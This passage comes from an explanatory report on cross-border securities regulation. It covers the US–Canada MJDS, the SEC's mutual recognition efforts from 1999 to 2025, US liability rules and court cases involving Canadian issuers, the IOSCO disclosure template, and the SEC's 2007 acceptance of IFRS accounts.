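The association argued that the original reason for the system still held, since Canadian and American disclosure rules were as similar as they had been in 1991. It also argued that the United States could have both a special arrangement with Canada and common securities rules for everyone, just as it belonged to both the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization. If the SEC disliked the eligibility tests or the way the system ran, the association said, the two countries could adjust them.

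The association also conceded in its letter that if the MJDS had not already existed, regulators would probably not spend resources on building a special arrangement between the two countries, because markets had become too global. But the system had been running for eight years, and companies on both sides of the border had come to rely on it.

This argument supports keeping the MJDS but gives little reason to extend it, because Britain and Australia could not point to eight years of existing practice. They would have had to persuade the SEC to set up a new system, and in 1999 the MJDS's own defenders doubted that doing so was worth the cost.

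The wider package ran into trouble for other reasons. More than a year after the package was launched, the business magazine CFO reported that business groups had declared it dead, although the SEC had not given up on it. Critics complained that the SEC was trying to fix parts of the process that worked. The new MJDS thresholds never took effect. The SEC made more progress on common standards. When it later accepted IFRS, companies from many countries no longer had to provide the reconciliation, and no separate agreement was needed for each country.

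### The mutual recognition plans of 2008

The SEC returned to agreements with individual partners in 2007, when two of its officials, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, published a plan for giving foreign firms easier access to American investors. Three initiatives followed in 2008:

- on 1 February, the SEC and the European Commission issued a joint statement on mutual recognition in securities markets;
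- on 29 May, the SEC announced a schedule for completing an agreement with Canada on the process for mutual recognition, which would have widened the existing relationship;
- on 25 August, the SEC made an arrangement with Australia's securities regulator and the responsible Australian minister.

These plans dealt more with stock exchanges and brokers than with prospectuses. They would have let a foreign exchange serve Americans while following mainly its home rules. Even if the plans had fully succeeded, an Australian mining company might still not have had an equivalent of Form F-10.

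None of the three led to another MJDS. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed three weeks after the Australian arrangement, and the plans stalled in the financial crisis. The crisis gave the SEC reason to put off relying more on other regulators, but it is a weaker explanation for why the SEC didn't take the plans up again in the following seventeen years. The SEC had already removed the reconciliation requirement for foreign companies using IFRS, so those companies had less to gain from a new agreement.

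### The question returns in 2025

The SEC asked about mutual recognition again in its June 2025 concept release. In 1985 it had wanted to make cross-border offerings easier, but by 2025 it was worried that too many foreign companies had light obligations in the United States without much supervision at home. Almost 55 per cent of the companies filing Form 20-F had at least 99 per cent of their share trading in the United States. Small companies accounted for most of the change since 2003.

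The SEC set out six possible responses, which it could combine:

- change the existing tests of a company's American ownership and business;
- require a minimum share of trading outside the United States;
- require a listing on a major foreign exchange;
- accept only companies from countries whose regulation the SEC has judged to be robust;
- set up new mutual recognition systems with selected countries;
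- accept only companies whose home regulator has signed an IOSCO agreement on sharing information in enforcement cases.

Signing the IOSCO agreement shows little about how much disclosure a country requires. The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Bermuda have all signed it, and the SEC thinks each has limited reporting requirements. A regulator may be willing to hand over bank records in a fraud case and still require almost nothing in an annual report.

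Assessing each country's regulation would test the home rules more directly. The SEC suggested that it might look for audited annual accounts, reports of interim results and important events, liability for false statements, effective enforcement and regular reviews of filings. A company would also have to be subject to those rules without exemption. A company that qualified would keep the lighter treatment that foreign companies already have, but would not automatically gain the right to use its home prospectus in the United States.

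Mutual recognition could give it that right. The SEC would require comparable protection for American investors, but not identical rules. It saw an advantage in being able to fit each system to the partner's law and change the system over time. Some countries would have to amend their own rules first, as Canada did before 1991.

The disadvantage is that assessing countries one by one takes time. The SEC also warned that its staff might not be able to respond quickly when a partner changed its law. If a partner let smaller companies disclose less, for example, American investors would get less information as soon as the change took effect, while the SEC might need months to study it and amend its own rules. If the SEC then withdrew recognition, companies that had planned their reports around the agreement would have to rewrite them. The SEC has had more than thirty years to learn how Canada's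 rules change.

A single system for several countries would save time. The SEC asked whether this was feasible when their laws differed so much. It also asked whether the MJDS was a good model and had caused any problems for investors, and which countries might qualify for a new system.

The SEC also asked whether foreign companies outside a new recognition system should face heavier duties than they do now, which could matter more to companies than any of the other questions. If the SEC made that change, an agreement with Britain might help British companies while leaving an Israeli company worse off than before. The SEC would then be using recognition to decide which companies keep their existing privileges rather than to add new ones.

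### What happens to the Canadian system now

The SEC did not ask for comments on changing the MJDS. Its staff left MJDS companies out of most of the analysis because the SEC had compared Canadian rules with its own when it adopted the system and found the arrangement "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors". The SEC says it has watched for changes in the law since then.

A narrower definition of "foreign private issuer" could still remove some Canadian companies from the MJDS, even if the system itself did not change, because a company generally has to be a foreign private issuer to use it. Mondaq's *SEC Requests Comment on Foreign Private Issuer Definition* notes that the SEC did not indicate whether a new definition would treat MJDS companies differently. The risk is clearer for the 74 Canadian companies that file Form 20-F. The SEC's tables suggest that about 40 of them would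 lose foreign private issuer status if at least half of a company's trading had to take place abroad.

Lawyers disagree about whether a second country will ever join. Parker Poe's *SEC Seeking Comment on Foreign Private Issuer Definition* (2025), a law firm's commentary, dismissed two options, apparently mutual recognition and the IOSCO agreement, as "non-starters", even under the SEC's present leadership. On this view, the SEC mainly wants to reach companies, including some in China, that use their foreign status to avoid American duties, and an agreement with a well-regulated country would do nothing about them.

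Lawyers at the Canadian firm Torys were more hopeful in the firm's quarterly bulletin in the summer of 2026. They thought the MJDS would probably survive intact and the SEC might offer similar arrangements to other countries. They reasoned that any new rules could vary with the strength of regulation in a company's home country.

Both are practitioners' predictions, not reports of what the SEC intends. The sceptical one fits the record better so far, since three attempts to go beyond Canada, in 1985, 2008 and 2025, have yet to produce an agreement on prospectuses. But recognition could now be more attractive to the SEC than it used to be. If the SEC takes privileges away from foreign companies in general, it will need a way to spare those properly supervised at home, and a list of recognised countries would do that.

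Comments on the concept release closed on 8 September 2025. The SEC still listed it as a concept release at the end of July 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons expected a proposal in the near to medium term. The proposal was on the SEC's agenda for October 2026, but agenda dates are not binding. Even after a proposal, the SEC would have to take comments and vote again before any company's status changed.

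In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let most companies listed in the United States register new securities with immediate effect and no prior review once they had reported for twelve months. It excluded foreign companies while it considers their status, and Mondaq notes that they would also lose access to the domestic registration forms. If the SEC adopts these rules, American companies will get the kind of fast registration that the 1998 package promised them. Canadian companies will still have the MJDS, but a British or Australian company may have to wait for a review that its American competitors can skip.

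The SEC has also made a much narrower accommodation for Canada. American law requires a company's directors, officers and large shareholders to report their trades in its shares. Foreign private issuers were exempt until Congress extended the requirement to their directors and officers. On 5 March 2026 the SEC exempted those who already report their trades in Canada. To do so, it had to compare only one Canadian reporting duty with one American duty, a far smaller task than judging a country's whole disclosure system.

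## Who answers for errors in an accepted foreign document?

When the SEC agreed to accept Canadian prospectuses in 1991, it gave up most of its form requirements but kept American liability law. A host country can separate the two because a form only lists the subjects a document must cover, while liability rules require whatever the company writes to be true and to include any facts needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A judge can apply that test whichever country drew up the list. The liability rules arguably became more important under the MJDS, since the SEC's staff stopped reading most Canadian prospectuses before the sale.

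### How the SEC kept its liability rules

Some people who commented on the SEC's drafts worried that a court might call a Canadian prospectus misleading just because it leaves out some items that American forms require. The SEC responded in the Federal Register by treating the Canadian requirements as its own, as if it had copied each one into the MJDS forms. A company that follows them in good faith, as Canadian regulators interpret them, has therefore met the American disclosure requirements too.

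A company that omits an item that Canada requires therefore breaks both countries' rules, though it doesn't automatically lose the right to use the MJDS for that deal. The SEC's assurance covers only the list of items, and the SEC warned in a footnote that an investor could still bring a fraud claim over an omission that made the document misleading.

Canada kept its own liability rules for American companies. The Ontario Securities Commission's draft of the common Canadian policy, *Companion Policy 71-101CP to National Instrument 71-101*, states under "Liability Unaffected" that the MJDS does not change the liability provisions of Canadian securities law. Canadian regulators can still halt a sale or refuse to clear a prospectus. They were a little less strict than the SEC about breaches of the home country's rules. An American company that breaks an SEC requirement may also have broken an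 equivalent Canadian one, depending on the circumstances.

### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Of the four main American provisions, two are in the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of new securities, and two are in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers later trading and regular reports.

| Provision | Who can sue | Whom they can sue | What they must prove | MJDS documents it reaches |
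|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers who can trace their securities to the registration | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters, and experts for their own parts | A material misstatement or omission; no intent, and usually no reliance | Registration statements, such as Form F-10 |
| Securities Act, section 12(a)(2) | Buyers in the public offering | Those who sold the securities or solicited the purchase for gain | A material misstatement or omission; no intent or reliance | The prospectus, and what sellers say about the offering |
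| Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who bought or sold the securities in the United States; also the SEC | Those who made the statement or took part in a fraudulent scheme | Intent or recklessness as well as a material misstatement; private investors must also prove reliance and loss | All of them, and press releases and spoken statements too |
| Exchange Act, section 18 | Investors who relied on a filed document and traded at a price it affected | Those who made the statement or caused the company to make it | A materially false or misleading statement, reliance and loss; no intent | Form 40-F, but not Form 6-K |

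Suppose the Toronto mining company sells shares at $10 with a prospectus that overstates its gold reserves, and the price drops to $6 when the error becomes public. Someone who bought in the offering can claim up to $4 a share under section 11. The company is liable even if its geologists made an honest mistake, although it can reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as a lower gold price, caused part of the drop. Directors and underwriters have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed what the prospectus said. Auditors and other experts are liable only for the parts they prepared, and only if they agreed to be named, which they do in the written consents attached to Form F-10.

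Section 12(a)(2) gives the same buyer a claim against the seller. She can return the shares and get her money back with interest, unless the seller proves that it took reasonable care and still could not have known of the error.

An investor who buys on the New York Stock Exchange a year later is in a weaker position. Under section 11 she must trace her shares to the faulty registration, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), but the new shares mix with millions of older ones once trading begins. She will probably have to use section 10(b) instead. Under that section she must prove a material misstatement or omission, a guilty state of mind, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss, as a federal judge set out in *In re Barrick Gold Securities Litigation* (2015). Her complaint must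 also give specific facts that point strongly to the guilty state of mind, before she has access to the company's internal papers.

Reliance is easier to prove if the shares trade in an efficient market, because courts then presume that investors relied on the market price and that the price reflected the false statement. Section 18 doesn't allow this presumption. The investor must have relied on the document itself, so the provision mainly suits large funds whose analysts can show that they read it.

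### When a complete Canadian document still misleads

A prospectus that covers every item on the Ontario form can still break American law. Greene and colleagues stress that an MJDS prospectus must include all information that is "material" in the American sense. The SEC's Rule 408 likewise requires the company to add any other material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers.

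The two countries define "material" differently, according to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *Guide for Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* (1991). In the United States, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy. Under Ontario's definition, a fact is material if it has, or could reasonably be expected to have, a significant effect on the securities' market price or value.

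Suppose the mining company states in its prospectus that it chooses contractors by open competition, but its chief executive secretly owns part of the firm that hauls its ore. That firm's contract is worth $1 million a year, and no one else could bid for it. Because the company is worth C$250 million, the directors might conclude that news of the contract would barely move the share price. But an American investor deciding whether to trust the chief executive could well consider it important. Even if the Canadian form does not require companies to disclose such contracts, leaving this one out makes the statement about open competition misleading.

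The difference in definitions is probably smaller in practice, because Ontario's courts and securities commission have looked to American cases when deciding what is material. The British Columbia guide described a larger gap for rights offerings. If a company left a material fact out of its rights offering circular, shareholders in Canada had no statutory claim for damages, but shareholders in the United States could have one because the company had filed the circular on Form F-7.

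In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an omission under the misstatement clause of Rule 10b-5 only if the omission makes something it did say misleading. Section 11 also covers the omission of a material fact that the rules required the company to state. For an MJDS prospectus, those rules are presumably the Canadian ones, since the SEC adopted them as its own.

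### Filed and furnished documents

An MJDS company *files* its annual report with the SEC on Form 40-F but only *furnishes* its other announcements on Form 6-K. The antifraud rules apply to both forms, but section 18 applies only to filed documents, so an investor can't sue a company under it over a Form 6-K.

The distinction between "furnished" and "filed" matters less than the words suggest, because an investor can still bring a section 10(b) claim over a furnished document. A company also gives up part of the advantage of furnishing if it incorporates a Form 6-K announcement into a prospectus by reference, since the announcement then becomes part of the registration statement and section 11 applies to it.

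### Getting a Canadian company into an American court

The SEC requires most companies using the MJDS to submit Form F-X, which names an agent in the United States to receive legal papers from investors who sue. The company also agrees to accept SEC subpoenas through the agent and to help the SEC's staff with their inquiries. If the agent resigns, the company must appoint another, and for companies using Form F-10 or Form 40-F this duty lasts until six years after they stop reporting to the SEC. A company making only a rights offering doesn't have to submit Form F-X, though it is supposed to name an American agent on the cover of Form F-7.

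Form F-X doesn't guarantee that an American court will hear the case. Investors in Philip Services, a bankrupt Canadian company, sued its directors and officers and others in New York for securities fraud. The trial judge dismissed the suits, ruling that New York was not the convenient place to hear them. In *Gabriel Dirienzo v. Philip Services Corporation* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the dismissal. One judge dissented strongly in *DiRienzo v. Philip Services Corp*, arguing that the majority had put new and unnecessary limits on a trial judge's discretion. The court reconsidered the case in 2002 and again reversed the dismissal.

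An investor who wins may still have to collect the money in Canada, where the company and its directors keep most of their assets. A Canadian court would first have to recognise the American judgment. An MJDS prospectus carries a warning about enforcement for this reason.

### Shares bought in Toronto

Many MJDS companies list their shares in both Toronto and New York, and since 2010 an investor's rights under section 10(b) have depended on where she bought her shares. The rule comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, in which Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York after the bank wrote down the value of its Florida mortgage company by more than $2 billion in 2001. They argued that much of the deception had taken place in Florida, but the Supreme Court held that section 10(b) covers only transactions in securities listed on American exchanges and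 domestic transactions in other securities.

That wording left open whether section 10(b) covers shares bought abroad if they are also listed in New York. The Second Circuit decided in *City of Pontiac v. UBS* (2014) that it does not. An Ohio pension fund that buys a mining company's shares on the Toronto exchange therefore has no claim under section 10(b), while a German fund that buys them in New York does.

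Lawyers now limit their cases to purchases that US law covers. When shareholders sued the Canadian miner Barrick Gold in 2017, they claimed only for people who had bought shares "in the United States or on a U.S.-based stock exchange", according to *In re Barrick Gold* (2018).

*Morrison* did less to limit the SEC. A month later, Congress included a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act meant to let the SEC and federal prosecutors, but not private investors, pursue a foreign fraud if significant steps took place in the United States or the fraud had a foreseeable and substantial effect there.

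### What happened in court

Barrick reports to the SEC on Form 40-F. An earlier class action against it, filed in 2013, concerned Pascua-Lama, a gold mine it was building on the Chile–Argentina border. In May 2009 Barrick announced that construction would cost $2.8 to $3.0 billion and that production would start in early 2013. The investors alleged that an engineering firm had already estimated the cost at more than $5 billion, and that an internal report in October 2010 called the budget infeasible and the timetable at least 18 months too short.

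Barrick raised its estimate several times, reaching $8 to $8.5 billion in November 2012, and confirmed that figure in its Form 40-F of 28 March 2013. Two weeks later it suspended work on the Chilean side. In October 2013 it stopped construction indefinitely.

The investors also alleged that Barrick had misled them about its environmental record. Barrick had promised Chile that it would keep toxic dust off nearby glaciers and build canals to control runoff from the site. In October 2010, its chief executive said that the project was not affecting the glaciers and that the company was complying with its permits. According to the complaint, the site didn't have enough water to keep the dust down, and Barrick had changed the canal plans without approval to save money. In May 2013, the media reported that Barrick had admitted 22 of the 23 violations that Chile's regulator alleged.

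In April 2015 Scheindlin dismissed one category of alleged misstatements but let most of the case go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. *In re Barrick Gold Securities Litigation*, a summary by Labaton Sucharow, one of the investors' law firms, reports that she found the investors had adequately alleged that Barrick knew it was breaking its environmental commitments. She allowed them to sue as a class in March 2016. Barrick settled for $140 million later that year, so no court decided whether its statements were fraudulent.

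Investors in Toronto could still seek a remedy. An Ontario judge has allowed claims over several of Barrick's statements to proceed, including some in its 2011 annual information form, according to *Barrick Gold*, a page on the case by the law firm Rochon Genova. A Canadian company's annual information form is also the core of its Form 40-F filing with the SEC, so the same document can expose the company to claims in both countries.

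Barrick fared better in the 2017 case, which concerned its statements about production and environmental risks at Veladero, a mine in Argentina. Buchwald (2018) dismissed the case before trial in *Broadfoot v. Barrick Gold Corporation et al*.

Kinross Gold, another Canadian miner that reports on Form 40-F, faced a class action in New York in 2012. It had bought a company that owned the Tasiast mine in Mauritania and then written down $2.9 billion of goodwill, mostly because of that mine. Investors alleged that Kinross had misled them about Tasiast's prospects. The court dismissed some claims in 2013 but let others proceed, and Kinross later settled for $33 million.

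The SEC can also bring a case itself, whichever annual form the company uses. SEC (2008) accused Biovail, a Canadian drug company listed in Toronto and New York, of repeatedly overstating its earnings and hiding losses. One allegation was that Biovail had exaggerated how much a truck accident contributed to a poor quarter. Biovail (2008) announced that it would pay $10 million to settle, without admitting the charges. Biovail (2009) reported that it also paid C$6.5 million, including legal costs, to settle a case brought by its home regulator, the Ontario commission, over accounting and disclosure practices from much the same period.

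### Does liability bring American disclosure back?

One objection to this arrangement is that it undoes much of the SEC's concession. If a company's lawyers fear an American lawsuit, they may write an American-style prospectus regardless of what the Canadian form requires. The company then has to guess what a court will expect it to disclose, which may be harder than following a list of required disclosures.

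There is some evidence that the risk of liability leads companies to disclose more than the rules require. The SEC noted in 1991 that companies selling securities in several countries tended to give all buyers the same information, even where local rules required less, because they worried about liability. Greene and colleagues warn MJDS companies that they may need to update some Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures when they issue a prospectus, even if no rule requires it, because readers may take those disclosures as a sign that the document is complete and accurate. Underwriters also have a reason to do more than the forms require, because their defence under section 11 depends on a reasonable investigation, even without an SEC review. They usually hire American lawyers to help with that investigation.

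Liability does add work, but the MJDS still saves a company a good deal. Under the SEC's good-faith rule, lawyers don't have to go through the American forms item by item. They can ask only whether an investor would be misled without some further fact. The company also keeps its Canadian accounts and usually avoids the wait for an SEC review, however many pages its lawyers add. Some of those pages would be there anyway, because American buyers expect them.

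The mining cases also give little support to the fear that courts will punish a company for using a Canadian form. The investors in Barrick complained mainly about the company's statements on its costs, timetable and permits. If those statements were false, they would have been just as false on an American form. But a few cases can't show how much more companies disclose because of liability. A better test would compare the prospectuses Canadian companies write for sales at home with those the same companies write for sales in both countries.

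A host country could remove the pressure by accepting the home country's liability rules along with its form. Its investors would then depend on a foreign regulator to review the document and on foreign law for a remedy. Under that arrangement, an American shareholder in a Canadian rights offering in 1991 would have had no statutory claim if the circular left out a material fact.

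## What did a shared international template add?

With a shared template, a host country does not have to depend on a foreign regulator's review. Securities regulators took eleven years to agree on the list of disclosures that the SEC adopted in 1999.

### Eleven years of drafting

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is a non-profit association of securities regulators and related bodies, with about 160 members in 1999. Its decisions do not bind its members, so each has to put a standard into effect under its own law. IOSCO's Technical Committee did most of the work on the list. The committee was made up of sixteen agencies, including the SEC, from some of the largest and most developed markets.

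The SEC's February 1999 proposal, *International Disclosure Standards*, traces the work to a 1987 study of offerings in several countries. In 1989 IOSCO recommended that regulators make it easier to use a single document, by harmonisation, reciprocity or any other means. That left open both methods the SEC had described in 1985. The committee then compared its members' rules and drafted a standard for each subject on which the members could agree. IOSCO's members reviewed the draft in May 1998 and endorsed it in September.

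In its resolution, IOSCO (1998) called the list a "high common denominator" of its members' systems. It offered the list as an alternative for foreign companies, which did not have to replace any country's domestic rules. The ten standards appear in IOSCO's *International Disclosure Standards for Cross-Border Offerings and Initial Listings by Foreign Issuers* (1998):

| Standard | Main contents |
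|---|---|
| 1. Identity of directors, senior management and advisers | Names and functions; main bankers and lawyers; auditors for the past three years |
| 2. Offer statistics and expected timetable | Size and price of the offer; dates; how to pay |
| 3. Key information | Selected figures for five years; debts; use of the proceeds; risk factors |
| 4. Information on the company | History, business, group structure and property |
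| 5. Operating and financial review and prospects | Managers' explanation of results, cash, borrowing and trends |
| 6. Directors, senior management and employees | Experience, pay, board practices, staff numbers and shareholdings |
| 7. Major shareholders and related party transactions | Large owners; dealings with insiders and connected companies |
| 8. Financial information | Three years of audited accounts; lawsuits; significant changes since the accounts |
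| 9. The offer and listing | Price history, underwriters, selling shareholders, dilution and expenses |
| 10. Additional information | Share capital, company constitution, important contracts, exchange controls and tax |

### How the SEC rewrote Form 20-F

Form 20-F is the ordinary annual report for foreign companies. They also use it to register securities for trading, and the SEC's prospectus forms for foreign companies refer to it for much of their content. In September 1999 the SEC replaced almost all of the form's first fourteen items with IOSCO's ten. It kept IOSCO's wording as far as possible so that companies would recognise the form as the American version of a standard used elsewhere.

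Two of the items show how much changed. The old requirements come from the SEC's descriptions and FindLaw's *Proposed Rule Changes*, a legal summary of the proposal.

| | Old Form 20-F | IOSCO's text | Form 20-F from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating and financial review | Item 9, "management's discussion and analysis", with fewer specific requirements on cash and borrowing | Explain the causes of material changes in the accounts; state whether working capital is sufficient; give research spending for three years; discuss known trends likely to have a material effect | Item 5, following IOSCO, with added instructions on US GAAP differences and inflation |
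| Major shareholders | Item 4, with a 10% threshold | Name holders of 5% or more, or of less if the home country requires it; give significant changes over three years and any different voting rights | Item 7, with the 5% threshold |

The SEC considered the new operating review essentially the same as the old one. FindLaw noted that the new version made several requirements on cash and borrowing explicit, but that companies generally covered these subjects already. Investors might have noticed little difference, though lawyers would have had to check the new wording.

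The changes to the rules on disclosing ownership and insider dealings mattered more. Suppose an Australian gold miner lists in New York and an investment fund owns 7 per cent of it. The new form requires the miner to name the fund, which the old form did not, and to report any significant change in the fund's stake over the past three years. The threshold for naming a shareholder is now 5 per cent, which the SEC already applied to American companies.

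The old form also required a foreign company to report dealings with insiders only if it told its shareholders about them or otherwise made them public. The new Item 7 made this disclosure mandatory. IOSCO's text covers a transaction that is material to the company *or to the related party*. For example, if a mining company's chief executive had a substantial stake in its haulage contractor, the company would have to report a $1 million contract that was vital to the contractor, even if the amount was trivial for the mine. With a specific requirement like this, the company's lawyers don't have to guess whether a court would consider the contract important to investors.

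The SEC also reduced the maximum age of the audited accounts a company could use to sell securities, generally from 18 months to 15. If a company's year ended in December, its 2000 accounts would be too old after March 2002, but its 2001 annual report wasn't due until the end of June. Unless it finished the new accounts early, it could not make an ordinary offering for up to three months. Some companies objected that they needed the time to prepare the reconciliation to US GAAP. The SEC adopted the 15-month limit anyway, but kept the 18-month limit for rights offerings and a few similar cases.

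On each of these points the common standard was stricter than the old American form for foreign companies, which counts against the worry that an international agreement will settle on the weakest rule any participating country has. But the regulators could set a high standard partly because they left out subjects they disagreed on. The SEC had recently begun to require disclosure of market risk, such as possible losses from changes in interest rates. IOSCO's members had not agreed on this, so the SEC kept its own item alongside the ten shared ones.

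### Why the SEC didn't wait for other countries

According to the SEC's final release, *International Disclosure Standards* (September 1999), all fifteen commentators supported harmonisation. Groups representing analysts and institutional investors were especially keen because they expected it to make companies easier to compare. A few wanted the SEC to see how many other countries accepted the standards first, and to make them optional. One suggested letting the more than 1,100 foreign companies already reporting keep using the old rules.

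The SEC refused to keep two sets of rules. It thought that they would complicate the system, and that quick action by one of the largest markets would encourage others to follow. This reasoning is sound, because a common form is of little use to the first country that adopts it, so every regulator has a reason to let others go first. But companies listed only at home and in the United States had to learn a new form even though they didn't need a document for a third market.

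The SEC's new form took effect on 30 September 2000, but the first annual reports using it were not due until 2001. The SEC estimated that an average company would spend 30 hours understanding and applying the changes, after which its yearly work would return to the previous 451 hours. It expected this figure to fall only if more countries accepted the standards, so by its own estimate the American change alone would not save companies any time on the American form.

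### What the template left out

The largest omission was a common set of accounting standards. IOSCO's text requires three years of audited accounts but lets the host country decide which accounting and auditing standards to accept. The SEC therefore kept the reconciliation to US GAAP. Several commentators told the SEC that common accounting standards mattered even more than the common form. IOSCO was reviewing international accounting standards, the forerunners of IFRS, in a separate project.

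The template covered only shares and similar securities that a company was selling for cash or listing on an exchange. It did not cover bonds, mergers, takeover bids, investment funds, start-ups with no operating history, or a company's duty to keep reporting afterwards. The SEC filled two of these gaps for its own purposes by applying the ten items to debt and to annual reports. IOSCO took longer to cover debt. IOSCO (2005) consulted on separate disclosure principles for "plain vanilla" corporate debt, and FSB (2007), an entry in the Financial Stability Board's collection of financial standards, describes the finished version as guidance.

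The host country also kept its own review process and liability rules. The SEC said the change would not alter liability under American securities law or how its staff reviewed documents. It also said it was not recognising any other country's documents. Even if the London Stock Exchange had already approved the Australian miner's prospectus, the SEC could still send the company a full set of comments.

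### Local rules on top of the common list

The SEC had hoped the common document would serve as an "international passport" after "a minimum of national tailoring". IOSCO gave examples of that tailoring in a second part of its text, which at 35 pages is longer than the standards themselves.

Suppose the Australian gold miner wants to list in London, New York and Hong Kong. Investors will want to know how much gold it can profitably extract, but the common standards don't cover reporting on mineral reserves. In 1998 Australia had a mandatory code for it, the SEC had an industry guide, and London and Hong Kong each had a separate chapter of listing rules. Hong Kong also required a valuation of all the company's land and buildings. If the miner published a profit forecast, accountants had to report on it for Hong Kong and generally for London too. Of the countries on IOSCO's list, only the United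 States required a statement about any arrangement to cover directors' legal liabilities.

Every host also had a general rule that overrode the list. The American and Ontario tests of what is material differed, and European law required companies to disclose whatever investors and their advisers needed for an informed assessment of the company. Australia generally had no list of specific items and required whatever investors and their advisers would reasonably expect to find. The SEC kept its own rule in the instructions to the new form. A company could therefore answer all ten standards in the same words everywhere and still omit something that one host required.

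What companies disclosed under the common items could also vary with home law. A company had to report each director's pay separately unless its home country didn't require this and the company hadn't published the figures elsewhere. So two companies could both comply even if only one disclosed what its chief executive earned.

The miner could still print one document for all its markets by including every country's additions. Companies were under some pressure to do this, because various countries required them to publish any important information they had released elsewhere. But a document that meets every country's rules is longer and more expensive than the short common document that the word "passport" suggests.

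### Where the standards spread

By September 1999 the London Stock Exchange had told the SEC that it would accept documents based on the standards and planned to write this into its listing rules. The SEC understood that Argentina, Italy and Mexico had adopted them for domestic purposes, which went further than IOSCO had asked. The February release also cited press reports that a government commission in Singapore had suggested using them for companies listed there.

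The European Union's 2003 Prospectus Directive later required the EU's detailed rules on prospectus contents to build on international standards, particularly IOSCO's. It also let a member state approve a prospectus that a non-EU company had written under its home country's law, if the prospectus followed international standards such as IOSCO's and the home country's requirements were equivalent to the EU's. The common template made recognition easier because the member state could compare the foreign rules with a list it already used.

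This is good evidence that regulators adopted the text, but it doesn't establish that companies used one document unchanged in several markets. We can infer from acceptance in London and New York only that a company could start from the same draft. Three years after the SEC's decision, in the lecture *Harmonization of Disclosure Standards for Cross-border Share Offerings*, Hicks (2002) still put the "international passport" in his subtitle as a question. A better test would compare the documents that companies filed in each country when they sold shares in several countries at once.

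### Template or recognition?

The template has a large advantage over the MJDS because the host country doesn't have to trust anyone else's review. The SEC could accept the same form from companies in Australia, Argentina and China without first studying how carefully each country's regulator read prospectuses.

For the same reason, the template saves companies less than the MJDS, which nearly eliminated SEC review before a sale. The template offers no comparable relief. If the SEC asks the gold miner to rewrite its risk factors while the London regulator is still commenting on the same pages, the company has to reconcile the two sets of demands or let the documents differ.

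Agreement on the text was slow as well. IOSCO took eleven years to produce a list that left out accounting, while the MJDS took six years from the SEC's first concept release. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IOSCO, because only two countries had to agree on the MJDS, and one of them changed several of its rules along the way. IOSCO's text also reached far more countries. It preserved existing arrangements by excluding companies that used the MJDS and offerings that EU companies made only within the EU.

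A template also protects the host's investors from changes in another country's rules, because each country has its own copy of the text. IOSCO's wording became American law, which the SEC can amend without asking IOSCO. But if several regulators amend their copies, companies will gradually return to writing different documents.

A group of countries can combine a shared template with mutual recognition, as the European Union was already doing in 1998. Its members shared a list of required contents, and once one country had approved an EU company's document, the others had to recognise it without approving it again, though they could require a translation. This was closer to a passport than anything IOSCO achieved, but it depended on directives that bound every member state.

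## Why did the SEC accept IFRS accounts, and on what conditions?

The new Form 20-F still required foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. In 2007 the SEC dropped that requirement for companies using IFRS, although the two standards still gave different profit figures. The SEC decided that IFRS could serve American investors well enough without matching US GAAP, provided companies used the IASB's own text and not a local version.

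### From the 2005 roadmap to the vote

EU law required companies listed on EU-regulated markets to use IFRS from their 2005 financial year. About seven thousand companies did so, and some of them also reported to the SEC. Until then the SEC's staff had seen relatively few IFRS accounts and had little evidence of how companies applied the standards.

In April 2005 the SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, published a staff roadmap for ending the reconciliation. European companies would file their first IFRS accounts in 2006. The staff would then check how faithfully and consistently the companies had applied the standards, and how far the American and international standard-setters had brought their rules together. If all went well, the SEC could drop the reconciliation by 2009, and perhaps as early as 2007. The roadmap didn't bind the commissioners, but it gave European companies a date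 to plan around. The EU was then considering whether to keep accepting US GAAP accounts from American companies.

The SEC kept to the early date. It proposed the change in July 2007, received about 125 comment letters, and approved the rule at a public meeting on 15 November (IAS Plus, *US SEC votes to drop the IFRS reconciliation*, 2007). It issued the full text, Release 33-8879, in December, and the Federal Register published it in January 2008 (SEC, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*, 2008).

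The rule took effect on 4 March 2008 and covered financial years ending after 15 November 2007, so a company with a December year-end could leave the reconciliation out of its 2007 annual report. Most supporters who commented on timing had suggested starting with the 2008 accounts, and some wanted to give investors longer to prepare. The SEC replied that it had no reason to delay because it was not waiting for any particular event.

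### Relying on a standard-setter the SEC does not control

When the SEC adopted the IOSCO template, it wrote the text into its own form and could amend it later. With IFRS, it agreed to accept any standards the IASB issued in future, as well as those it had already read. The SEC admitted that its relationship with the IASB, where its view would be one of many, was less direct than its relationship with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US GAAP under the SEC's oversight.

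That made the IASB's governance important. Most commentators thought its procedures were sound. A few wanted members from more parts of the world, and the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, wanted the membership to reflect investors' interests more closely. The SEC joined the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and IOSCO in proposing a monitoring body through which public authorities could hold accountable the trustees who oversee the IASB. It began work in 2009.

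Funding was the harder problem. The trustees' organisation, now called the IFRS Foundation, depended partly on voluntary contributions, and fewer than 200 companies and other organisations helped finance it. A large contributor that disliked a draft standard could threaten to stop paying, and investors might suspect such threats even if nobody ever made one. The CFA Institute, the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and Goldman Sachs were among those who raised the issue.

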